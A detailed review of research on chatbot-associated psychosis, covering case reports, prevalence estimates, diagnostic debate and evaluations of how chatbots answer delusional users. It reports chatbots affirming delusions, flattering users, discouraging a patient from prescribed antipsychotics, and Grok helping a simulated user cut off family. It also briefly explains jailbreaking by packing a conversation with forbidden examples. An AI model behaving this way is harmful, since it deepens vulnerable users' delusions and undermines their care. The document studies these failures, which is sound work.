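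The studies also differ in more obvious ways that are just as hard to correct for. Bergson and colleagues used more search words and covered ten more months, so they should have found more cases. They also studied a single American medical centre, whose patients may get some care elsewhere, while the Danish records cover nearly all hospital psychiatry in a region.

The affected patients seem somewhat similar in the two places. Their median age was 27.5 in Tennessee and 28 in Denmark, and 68 per cent were men in Tennessee and 61 per cent in Denmark. But 15 of Vanderbilt's 17 neutral users were also men, so the high share of men may reflect whose chatbot use staff hear about more than who is affected.

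### What clinicians report informally

As far as Bergson and colleagues' references show, no other hospital has published a search like these two, but many clinicians have given reporters their own tallies. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises *The New York Times*'s interviews with more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, who described mostly negative experiences. A forensic psychiatrist in California said that in one year she had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and that chatbots had intensified delusional thinking in two of them before the crimes. Some clinicians also described good uses, such as practising skills.

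These tallies partly overlap with the published research, so adding up newspaper interviews, case reports and record reviews will count some people twice. One of the clinicians, a Vanderbilt psychologist, had seven such patients in a year, some of whom may be among Bergson and colleagues' 28 patients. Another case, a health worker who thought her dead brother was communicating through a chatbot, is almost certainly the UCSF patient described below.

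Torous is more doubtful that press accounts describe the typical patient. He told the Harvard Gazette that what clinicians see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics "seems very different" from those accounts.

### The woman who looked for her brother

Case reports include details that the Aarhus paper had to omit under Danish privacy rules. One of the first came from UCSF, where clinicians read the chat logs of a 26-year-old woman and published her case as *You're Not Crazy*. Her first episode is better evidence about the chatbot than her relapse, which had several possible causes (see the previous section).

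She worked in medicine, understood how language models work and had never been psychotic or manic. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and ADHD, and described herself as prone to "magical thinking". She started using GPT-4o after being on call had left her 36 hours short of sleep. She asked it about mundane things and about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wanted to know whether he had made an AI copy of himself for her to find.

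She stayed up another night pressing ChatGPT to "unlock" information about her brother and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT replied that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a long list of traces he had left online, and wrote that emerging "digital resurrection tools" would let her build an AI that sounded like him. As she grew more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

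Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and convinced that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics, one after another. Her delusions resolved on the third, and she went home after seven days. She relapsed three months later, again believing she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She spent three days in hospital.

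In the logs, she raised the idea of a digital brother, and the chatbot first contradicted part of it and then gave her material to build on. Her clinicians concluded that ChatGPT had "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the first episode. They thought the relapse was evidence against such a role, since those delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Akanksha Dadlani, a Stanford psychiatrist who was not involved, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that a retrospective report like this can establish only correlation.

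### The student and the tariffs

A newer Danish case has fewer competing explanations. In *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard (2026) describe a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He started using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice on self-development and wrote to it about deeply personal matters.

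Over eight weeks he developed a severe manic episode. After the United States imposed tariffs in April 2025, he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to protect Europe by predicting the stock market. Munkholm and Østergaard report that ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He contacted several politicians with his ideas. As his behaviour grew more erratic, he entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, but staff then gave him sedatives (benzodiazepines) against his will. The mania and delusions faded gradually after he went home. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full time.

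He had no history of drug use or physical illness, and a physical examination found nothing wrong, so he is the best candidate so far for what the Vanderbilt raters would call a catalyst case. He also closely resembles the invented patient in Østergaard's 2023 editorial who emailed Al Gore.

Munkholm and Østergaard conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots "can lead to development of severe delusions", but the support is weak. Bipolar disorder often begins in early adulthood, sometimes under stress such as that of writing a thesis. Some of the patient's heavy chatbot use may also have been a symptom of his mania. As with the letters from relatives, cases that fit the hypothesis are more likely to reach Østergaard than cases that don't.

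### The London man and the mushrooms

The fullest published chatbot transcript comes from a patient whose doctors did not think the chatbot was the main cause of his psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the London psychiatrists Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried magic mushrooms and a liquid preparation of the same drug, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He was also under stress at work, in debt from gambling and still affected by a parent's death.

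He talked to ChatGPT at length that week, for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". He came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study its link with AI. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT answered that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it wrote, "You're not broken. You're expanding". It added that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanting care. This gave him a reason to think asking about mania showed he didn't have it.

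ChatGPT sensibly advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it also offered branding suggestions for spreading his revelations, and it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the emergency department had prescribed. He refused the drug, citing the chatbot's advice.

This refusal is the most concrete harm in any of the case reports, because the prescription, the chatbot's reply and the patient's decision are all on record. But he might have refused without the chatbot too. He accepted olanzapine in hospital, then later stopped taking it in a private unit, when he had cut back on chatbots and doctors judged him capable of deciding for himself.

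Doctors initially detained him under the Mental Health Act, and his care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". He improved over two weeks, then spent six weeks in the private unit, where he was hypomanic at first but recovered without antipsychotics. He was also sleeping and abstaining from drugs as he recovered, so it is impossible to tell how much the ban contributed. He later wrote that he had used AI reliably for years and had come to trust it, and that during the episode he began ignoring his family, friends and doctors. He added that the same prompt in a different language model produced a suggestion to speak to a doctor, but one reply is not enough to compare the two models fairly.

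Drug use complicates other reports too. In *Machine Madness*, Caldwell and Ho (2025) describe a 41-year-old man who used AI heavily at work and became psychotic. He had a history of psychosis brought on by substances, including anabolic steroids and cannabis.

### A younger patient, and what the cases share

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes the youngest patient in these reports, a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department after she had gone a week without sleep. She had grandiose delusions and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

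The patient had been lonely and bullied, had a history of anxiety and depressive symptoms, and had relatives with mood disorders. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a virus. Her mania resolved within three weeks of treatment, but she became depressed about two months after she first came to hospital, and doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. This makes it more likely that she had an underlying illness that would have appeared eventually. The chatbot may still have affected when it appeared and how bad the first episode was. She said she would stay up for five hours at night talking to it.

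Three of these four patients (the student, the London man and the girl) were manic, and the UCSF clinicians thought the fourth might have been. Østergaard's separate hypothesis about mania, which emphasizes lost sleep and a chatbot that matches the user's elation, may therefore explain these reports at least as well as the idea of a sycophantic loop that strengthens false beliefs. But four published cases can't show how often mania is involved. Only seven of Vanderbilt's 28 patients were diagnosed with bipolar disorder, compared with seven diagnosed with schizophrenia and eight with unspecified psychosis.

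### The review of press reports

Morrin, who co-wrote the London report, also led the main review of cases from the news media. The review has appeared in several versions. *Delusions by design?*, a conference abstract by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), covers about 15 cases. The King's College London team had 17 when it spoke to Scientific American for *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, and the full article in *The Lancet Psychiatry* covers 20, according to Augustin and colleagues.

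Morrin and his co-authors found three recurring themes. Some users believed they were having a spiritual awakening or had a messianic mission, others that the chatbot was sentient or godlike, and others that it loved them. Many began with practical tasks and gradually became fixated. In a passage quoted by Slashdot, Morrin writes that chatbots might "validate or amplify delusional or grandiose content", particularly in users who are already vulnerable. According to the conference abstract, the evidence points to chatbots reinforcing delusions, not creating schizophrenia from nothing.

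The clinical cases fit the three themes only loosely. The London man's spiritual awakening is a clear match, but the student's plan to defend Europe from tariffs doesn't involve a mystical or loving machine. Reporters may favor stories in which the chatbot is a character and miss those in which it is more of an assistant.

Press accounts are also weak evidence that a person was healthy beforehand. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), Morrin's team acknowledges that it cannot tell which people in these reports already had risk factors for psychosis. In the UCSF case, a newspaper could truthfully have described a young medical professional with no history of psychosis, but it took a careful clinical history to reveal the stimulant use, lost sleep and magical thinking.

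Reviews of the academic literature cannot add much yet because there is little to review. Diel and colleagues found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented scenarios. Many of the newer papers also come from the same few people. Morrin, for example, is an author of the London case report, the press review, the "amplification spiral" paper and one of the main papers on whether AI psychosis should be a diagnosis.

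### Is AI psychosis a condition of its own?

The Vanderbilt researchers called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon" in their preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, but left that phrase out of the journal article. Clinicians can agree that such patients exist and still disagree about whether those patients have a distinct condition.

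*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the arguments for recognising a separate diagnosis, without endorsing it. In the reported cases, people usually have delusions but seldom hallucinations or disordered speech. They withdraw from other people, as many patients with schizophrenia do, but direct their social energy towards the chatbot. They also hand over decisions to it willingly, whereas patients with classic delusions of control feel that an outside force is controlling them against their will.

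A recognised name could also remind clinicians to ask about chatbots, help researchers agree on criteria and let regulators count cases. Au Yeung and colleagues compare the phenomenon to internet gaming disorder, which psychiatrists listed as a condition for further study before gaming disorder entered the International Classification of Diseases. Adrian Preda, a psychiatrist at the University of California, Irvine, told the Wall Street Journal in *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* that chatbots "simulate human relationships" and that nothing in history had done that before.

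The claim about symptoms is the weakest of these arguments, because it rests largely on press reports. The 13-year-old girl heard voices, and the UCSF patient was disorganised when she reached hospital. Any psychiatrist would recognise both symptoms from cases that didn't involve chatbots.

Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, argue against making "AI psychosis" a new category. They draw on an old distinction in psychiatry between the form of an experience, such as a delusion, and its content, such as what the delusion is about. A belief that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease, which need different treatment. Diagnosing all of these patients with "neighbour psychosis" would be unhelpful, and grouping patients because their delusions involve AI could be just as unhelpful.

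The Vanderbilt results support this objection. Between them, the 28 patients with AI psychosis had seven diagnoses, including schizophrenia, bipolar disorder, depression with psychotic features and substance-induced psychosis. Their histories of hospital admission, medication and suicide attempts did not differ significantly from those of the other two groups, though with groups this small, the study could have missed real differences.

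Nielsen and Osler also object to the term "AI-induced psychosis" because it treats one influence as the cause. They compare it to talking about "job loss psychosis". This is a fair point about wording, but they also suggest that clinicians would be seeing many more cases if chatbots could make healthy people psychotic. That doesn't follow, because a medicine can cause a serious reaction in one user in 100,000 and doctors may take years to notice. They wrote in May 2026 that the field had no systematic empirical research, which overlooks the Aarhus study.

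Some critics would keep the idea but change the name. According to a mailing-list post, *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told *WIRED* that "psychosis is a misnomer" and that "AI delusional disorder" would be better. But a delusion alone counts as psychosis, as an expert explains in the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*. MacCabe's term would also poorly describe someone in a manic episode. In *Playing with the dials of belief*, Morrin and two colleagues use "AI-associated delusions", which leaves the question of cause open. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, keep the popular term but use it only as a description.

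The name can affect patients whatever its scientific merits. Nielsen and Osler worry that people who are attached to a chatbot, but not psychotic, will avoid seeking help for fear of the label. They admit that the alarming name is also useful for pressuring companies. Au Yeung and colleagues add that people may start to interpret their experiences through a label they found online, or even one a chatbot suggested.

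For now, those sceptical of a separate diagnosis have the better case. A doctor can diagnose mania or schizophrenia and record heavy chatbot use as a possible contributor, as the London doctors did when they diagnosed a substance-induced manic episode. A separate diagnosis would be useful if these patients recovered differently or needed different treatment, but nobody has yet followed enough of them to know. The London man himself named several causes, calling his illness a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis".

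## How common is the problem?

Nobody knows how often chatbots make psychiatric patients worse. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many patients used chatbots in a given period and how many of them were harmed as a result. Olsen and her co-authors knew neither number, because staff recorded only some of the harm and nobody asked all 53,974 patients whether they used a chatbot. They therefore warn that their results "do not speak to the incidence rate", the rate at which new cases occur.

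The published numbers do allow three percentages, which mean very different things.

| Calculation | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of 53,974 | 0.07% | patients with a note suggesting possible harm, among everyone the service saw |
| 126 of 53,974 | 0.23% | patients with any note that matched the search, among everyone the service saw |
| 38 of 126 | 30% | patients with a note suggesting possible harm, among those with a matching note |

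The 0.07 per cent figure probably understates the harm, because the search could find only what staff had happened to write down. Some of the 38 patients may have come to no harm, since the readers counted anyone whose chatbot use *potentially* contributed to symptoms. But even if half of them were counted by mistake, 20 unrecorded cases in the whole region would be enough to make the figure too low.

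The 30 per cent almost certainly overstates the risk to users, because staff mostly mentioned chatbots when they seemed relevant. This kind of percentage depends heavily on who gets into the sample. In the Vanderbilt records, 28 of the 45 patients with documented chatbot use (62 per cent) had what Bergson and colleagues call AI psychosis. That is twice the Danish share, but it isn't evidence of twice the risk, because Bergson and colleagues included only patients with a psychotic disorder, which left out nearly everyone likely to use a chatbot without becoming psychotic.

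### How many patients use chatbots?

The most useful number would be the share of chatbot-using patients who get worse within a year because of the chatbot. Surveys can at least suggest how many patients use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* surveyed new patients at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany, between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 who answered, 245 (30.1 per cent) had consulted a chatbot about their mental health.

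If the same share of the Danish patients had done so, there would have been about 16,000 users, and the 38 cases would be about 1 in 430 of them. Dividing instead by the number of patients with a matching note gives a risk of 1 in 3. The true risk to users is probably somewhere between these figures, but the range is too wide to guide anyone.

The German figure is only a rough substitute because the Essen patients were all adults, they answered after the period covered by the Danish notes, and the question left out people who used chatbots only for other things. Other surveys give higher figures. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites one in which 38 per cent of 771 Dutch adults with a past or present mental health condition had talked to generative AI about psychological complaints, and another in which 49 per cent of 499 such adults in the United States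 had used it for mental health support.

The Essen survey also shows that researchers find much more chatbot use when they ask patients directly than when they search clinical notes. At that one clinic, 121 patients said they had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, almost as many as the 126 patients in the whole Danish service whose notes matched the search over 33 months. Of the 121, 82 had found the chatbot unhelpful. A clinician would probably want to know about unhelpful answers, even if they weren't necessarily harmful.

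### Denmark and Tennessee

The fairest comparison with Vanderbilt uses only the 11 Danish patients whose main problem was delusions, or about 20 in every 100,000 of the service's patients. At Vanderbilt, 28 of the 215,712 patients who received mental health care had AI psychosis, or about 13 in every 100,000.

Chance could easily explain this gap. The two studies found 39 such patients in total, 11 of them in Denmark. If the underlying share were the same in both places, Denmark would be expected to have about 8. The differences in method between the two studies matter more, and some would widen the gap while others would narrow it.

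The two percentages are similar partly because both have a very large denominator, made up mostly of people who were never psychotic. Bergson and colleagues counted only patients with a psychotic diagnosis but divided by everyone in mental health care. If, say, 5 per cent of everyone in care had a psychotic disorder, the share among people with such a disorder would be 0.26 per cent, twenty times higher. That figure would be more relevant to a psychiatrist treating someone with schizophrenia, but neither study reports the number needed to calculate it.

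The agreement between Denmark and Tennessee is some evidence that staff in two very different health systems record these cases at similarly low rates, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the cases occur.

### Why the notes increased

Olsen and her co-authors report that the number of notes containing a search term, 181 in total, rose over time. Aarhus University describes this as an increase in notes about *potentially harmful* use. The paper's wording is more reliable, and it makes the trend less alarming, because the 181 notes also cover patients who got help with practical tasks or used a chatbot to learn about their illness.

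The paper's text gives no separate trend for the 38 patients with possible harm. A trend would be hard to see anyway, because 38 patients over the thirty months after ChatGPT's launch is little more than one a month.

Growing use is the simplest explanation for the increase. In November 2025, McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (2026). Of these, 19.2 per cent had asked a chatbot for advice about their mental health, up from 13.1 per cent in the team's 2024 survey, which worded the question slightly differently. Use among Danish patients may not have grown in the same way, but it would be odd if it had stayed flat while chatbots spread elsewhere.

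Staff were also becoming more familiar with chatbots. In early 2023, a nurse who had never heard of ChatGPT might have written that a patient "talks to a program on his computer", which the search would miss. Two years later she would probably have used the name, raising the count even if the patients had not changed. Greater alertness to possible harm is a weaker explanation, because the well-known press stories came late in the period.

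The models changed too. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update lasted only three days, so it can't explain an increase over two and a half years. GPT-4o itself is a more plausible explanation because it was available for the last thirteen months of the Danish notes, but its release coincided with rapid growth in the number of users.

Growing use of chatbots probably explains most of the increase, because it would have raised the numbers even if staff and models had stayed the same. To check for other causes, the researchers could publish the share of matching notes that suggested harm in each half-year. If that share stayed at around 30 per cent, there would be little reason to think that chatbots had become more harmful. A rising share would be harder to interpret, because staff might just have become quicker to notice harm.

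### Is it the tip of the iceberg?

Østergaard's phrase implies that most cases go unseen, and there is good reason to believe this. In the American survey, 63.3 per cent of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Only 16.4 per cent had told a trusted adult, such as a parent, teacher or doctor. If the Danish patients were as unlikely to tell anyone, staff would have heard from at most one user in six. Multiplying the 38 cases by six gives about 230 patients, or 0.43 per cent of the service's patients.

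This calculation is very crude, because people who become seriously ill can't always keep their chatbot use private. A patient who arrives in the emergency department convinced that ChatGPT has chosen him will probably tell someone, or a relative will, while a patient who asks it for reassurance forty times a day may never mention it. The missing cases are therefore likely to be milder on average than the ones in the notes, so it would be a mistake to multiply the 11 patients with delusions by six.

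Some cases also occur among people who have never had contact with psychiatric services. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 accounts of harm, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Only 32.4 per cent of the accounts reported previous mental illness, and 5.9 per cent reported previous psychosis. The researchers judged that delusions were present in 102 accounts. All the accounts came from people who responded to a survey about chatbot harm, so they can't show how common the problem is either, and a relative may not know about someone's earlier illness. Still, they suggest that a search of psychiatric records would miss many people even if staff asked every patient about chatbot use.

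The iceberg metaphor has weaknesses, though. Some of the 38 patients may have been getting worse for other reasons, and nobody has measured whether the number of hidden cases is as huge as the metaphor suggests. Suppose that chatbot use worsened symptoms in only half of the 38 patients, and that the notes captured one such case in ten. There would then be 190 cases, or 0.35 per cent of the patients. If the notes captured only one in a hundred, there would be 1,900, or 3.5 per cent. Both figures are consistent with what Østergaard said, but a health service might respond to them very differently.

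Clinicians could narrow this down by asking 1,000 of the service's patients, chosen at random, and where possible a relative of each, about chatbot use and any harm from it. If the true share were 0.07 per cent, the figure from the notes, they would expect to find one case or none. Ten cases would suggest a share of about 1 per cent, fourteen times higher. Finding none would make a true share above about 0.3 per cent unlikely (statisticians divide three by the number of people asked). Such a survey would still rely on patients' and relatives' opinions about what had caused the harm, but not on what staff happened to write down.

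### OpenAI's 0.07 per cent

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's own data. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that around 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

OpenAI's figure matches the Danish 0.07 per cent by coincidence. OpenAI counted signs of illness in what people typed during one week, whatever the cause. Olsen and her co-authors counted psychiatric patients over 33 months whose chatbot use may have contributed to any kind of symptom, including eating disorders and anxiety. Counting only patients whose main problem was delusions or mania, the symptoms OpenAI counted, lowers the Danish figure to at most 15 patients, or 0.028 per cent.

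A third figure is similar in size to the first two but measures something different from either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million interactions with the chatbot Claude and found that 0.076 per cent of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality.

| | Aarhus study | OpenAI | *Who's in Charge?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.076% |
| What it counts | patients with possible harm in their notes | users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | conversations that could severely distort a user's view of reality |
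| Out of | patients of a psychiatric service | ChatGPT users active that week | conversations on Claude.ai |
| Period | 33 months | a week | 12 to 19 December 2025 |

According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week by February 2026. The company did not update the 0.07 per cent figure there, but if that share had not changed, it would amount to about 630,000 people a week.

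By NIMH's estimates, a population of 900 million would have between 135,000 and 900,000 new cases of psychosis every year without any chatbots, and many more people would already be living with a psychotic illness or bipolar disorder. Some of these people will write to ChatGPT while unwell, so it doesn't follow that ChatGPT had made 630,000 people ill.

Many of the flagged users may not be ill. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If two of 10,000 users showed signs of psychosis, a detector that caught both and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others would flag about seven people, or 0.07 per cent, and five of them would be false alarms. OpenAI does not report its error rate alongside the estimate, and it warns that later measurements may not be comparable. The detector will also miss people who have delusions but don't write about them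 to the chatbot.

Becker's Behavioral Health reports OpenAI's weekly figure as a share of users in a given month. The monthly share would be different, because some of the people flagged change from week to week. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure, 0.013 per cent of patients, "converges with" OpenAI's estimates. But OpenAI's share of users is more than five times higher, and its 0.01 per cent is a share of messages, which can't confirm a share of patients.

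OpenAI's data are more useful for comparing problems with each other. The company estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, about twice the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania. In the Danish notes, however, delusions were more common than suicidality and self-harm. Perhaps staff are more likely to record a strange belief about ChatGPT than to learn that a suicidal patient has been confiding in it.

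### What clinicians and young adults report

Surveys of clinicians produce much larger percentages, which are easy to misread. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes an April 2026 survey of 1,242 American psychologists, in which 15 per cent said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* makes clearer that this is 15 per cent of the psychologists whose patients used chatbots for things like therapy or companionship, not 15 per cent of patients.

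The share of psychologists who have seen a case can be much larger than the share of patients affected. If each of these psychologists had seen 60 patients who used chatbots, only about 1 in 370 of those patients would need to be affected for 15 per cent of the psychologists to have seen at least one case. The real proportion could be higher or lower, because the association did not report how many such patients each psychologist had. Only 6.3 per cent of the psychologists invited completed the survey, and those with a worrying case to report may have been keener to take part.

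The same psychologists reported benefits more often than delusions. Forty-one per cent said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills, while 36 per cent had seen some dependency. Nearly all (97 per cent) agreed that chatbots *may* reinforce delusional beliefs or negative behaviours, but this is an opinion about what could happen and doesn't show how often it does.

*The New York Times*'s interviews with more than 100 clinicians are even less useful for estimating a rate, because nobody has published how many patients those clinicians treated in total. The California psychiatrist reported two cases among about 30 people, but everyone in that group had been charged with a violent felony.

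The best evidence on generative AI use among the people most at risk comes from a July 2025 survey of Americans aged 18 to 25, which Buck and Maheux (2026) report in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They used a 21-item questionnaire about unusual experiences, such as odd beliefs or fleeting hallucinations, and the distress these caused. Of the 846 respondents who had used generative AI, 241 scored high enough to be considered at elevated risk of psychosis.

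Young adults at elevated risk were no more likely than those at low risk to have tried generative AI, but more of them used it several times a day (22 against 9.9 per cent). They were also about twice as likely to regard it as a therapist (46.5 against 22.0 per cent). They did not spend significantly longer on each session, which is slightly surprising given how often very long conversations appear in the case reports.

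Buck and Maheux also asked participants whether they agreed with statements about delusion-like experiences with AI, including paranoid thoughts about it and using it to reinforce grandiose beliefs. Depending on the statement, between 13.3 and 30.7 per cent of the elevated-risk group agreed. These figures are hundreds of times higher than the Danish 0.07 per cent, but agreeing with a statement in an online survey is very different from having a delusion. The risk questionnaire is also broad. It put more than a quarter of the participants in the elevated-risk group, and only a small fraction of that group are likely ever to become psychotic.

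The survey took place at a single point in time, so heavy use could have followed from the unusual experiences or contributed to them. Either way, heavy use is a reason not to apply figures for the average ChatGPT user to psychiatric patients. If people prone to psychosis use chatbots twice as often as others, they are more exposed to any harm chatbots cause, and they may also be more easily harmed.

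## How do chatbots respond when a user voices a delusion?

Many chatbots accept a delusional idea when a user voices it, and some add to it, especially in long conversations. Østergaard's hypothesis about sycophancy depends on this behavior, which is the easiest part of the hypothesis to test because researchers can send the same messages to several chatbots and compare the replies without putting a patient at risk. Some recent models do much better than those available when staff wrote the Danish notes, but others still do badly.

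### How training on approval produces sycophancy

To turn a language model into a helpful assistant, companies commonly use a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works roughly like this:

1. The model writes two or more replies to the same message.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. The company trains a second model on many such choices, so that it can predict how people would score a new reply.
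4. The company adjusts the chatbot until its replies score highly.

A chatbot can learn to flatter users without anyone asking for flattery during training. Suppose a user asks whether his perpetual-motion machine could work. One reply calls the idea fascinating and suggests refinements, and the other explains why the machine can't work. If people prefer the first kind of reply even 55 per cent of the time, the scoring model will tend to give flattery higher scores. The last step of training, which adjusts the chatbot to get the highest score, can then make it flatter users in far more than 55 per cent of its replies.

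*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) adds that users engage more with agreeable chatbots, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep them agreeable. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) points out that chatbots also invent facts. This makes sycophancy worse, since the chatbot can supply false evidence for whatever the user already believes.

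In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The company said afterwards that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

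In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested the original GPT-4o from May 2024 and found that it already went along with delusions. They note that reports of such delusions were rare until about a year later, after several updates had made the model more sycophantic. The timing fits Østergaard's hypothesis, but growth in the number of users and in press attention could also explain the rise in reports.

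### Replies to a single message

For a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages that someone with psychotic symptoms might send, covering unusual thoughts, suspiciousness, grandiosity, disturbed perception and disorganised speech. They matched each one with an ordinary message of similar length and wording, then sent all 158 to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free product. Two clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

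All three versions did worse on the psychotic messages. According to NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, a research summary for clinicians, the odds of a less appropriate rating were higher for these messages than for ordinary ones: 43 times higher with the free product, 14 times with GPT-4o and 9 times with GPT-5 Auto. An analysis of all three versions together put the free product's figure at 26, so news reports of the study may give different numbers.

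These are ratios of odds, which are easy to mistake for ratios of rates. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) makes this mistake when it says GPT-5 Auto gave less appropriate replies at nine times the rate. If, for example, 5 per cent of replies to ordinary messages were less than fully appropriate, odds nine times higher would mean about 32 per cent for psychotic messages, roughly six times the rate. Odds 43 times higher would mean about 69 per cent.

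The newer paid model was probably better than the free product, but the ranking of all three is uncertain. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that the three models' confidence intervals overlapped. It also notes that people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, in which case many of them would use the free product.

The test shows that ChatGPT handled psychotic messages badly more often than ordinary ones. This doesn't show much, because it is much easier to reply appropriately to an everyday question than to someone who thinks the neighbours are reading his mind. The ratings also combined different failings. A reply that questioned the delusion but didn't suggest seeing a doctor might have scored the same as one that mildly agreed with it. Shen and colleagues plan to study these failings separately. They sent each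 message only once and on its own, whereas the patients in the case reports had been talking to chatbots for days or weeks.

### Why long conversations are different

Companies have known for years that chatbots can become less reliable in long conversations. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Microsoft temporarily limited the length of chats with its Bing chatbot in 2023 after finding that long ones were more likely to stray from the intended tone. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations.

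This happens because a chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, up to a limit known as the context window. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words, so the earliest parts of a long conversation stopped affecting its replies. GPT-4o could take in more than 90,000. If dozens of earlier replies have treated a man as a chosen messenger, the next reply is more likely to do the same.

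Nicholls and colleagues compare this to a known way of defeating safety training, in which people fill a conversation with examples of the forbidden behaviour until the model imitates it. A user with delusions may do something similar without meaning to.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early attempt to test chatbots over several messages, tested eight models on 16 scenarios of 12 turns each. Nicholls and colleagues used a much longer conversation, with 116 turns, which they held with GPT-5.0 Instant in September 2025. One of them pretended to be "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually became convinced that he was living in a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself "Anima", claiming to be conscious and helping Lee keep a log of evidence.

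In December 2025 the researchers gave this conversation to five other models as if it were their own. Each model received none of it, the first 50 turns or all 116, followed by a new message from Lee, such as one saying he wanted to stop his psychiatric medication or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. People who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for several kinds of risky behaviour, such as accepting or adding to the delusion, and safe behaviour, such as challenging the delusion or suggesting outside help.

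| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | riskier |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 1.51 | 0.37 | riskier and less safe |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | safer |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | safer |

GPT-4o's average risk rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full conversation, while GPT-5.2 Instant's fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after 50 turns. Without any history, GPT-5.2 Instant sometimes treated Lee's claims as philosophy or metaphor, but with the history it quoted his earlier remarks back to him as warning signs. When Lee wanted a letter telling his family about the simulation, it declined and instead drafted one asking them for support.

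Grok was already risky without any history (1.65). When Lee said he wanted to cut off his family, it explained how to block their messages and suggested changing his phone number. It also encouraged him in response to a metaphorical message about suicide, and did much the same in four of five repeats. Nicholls and colleagues think Grok tended to treat strange messages as an invitation to write fiction together. This is a serious weakness because someone sincerely describing a delusion can sound a lot like someone making up a story.

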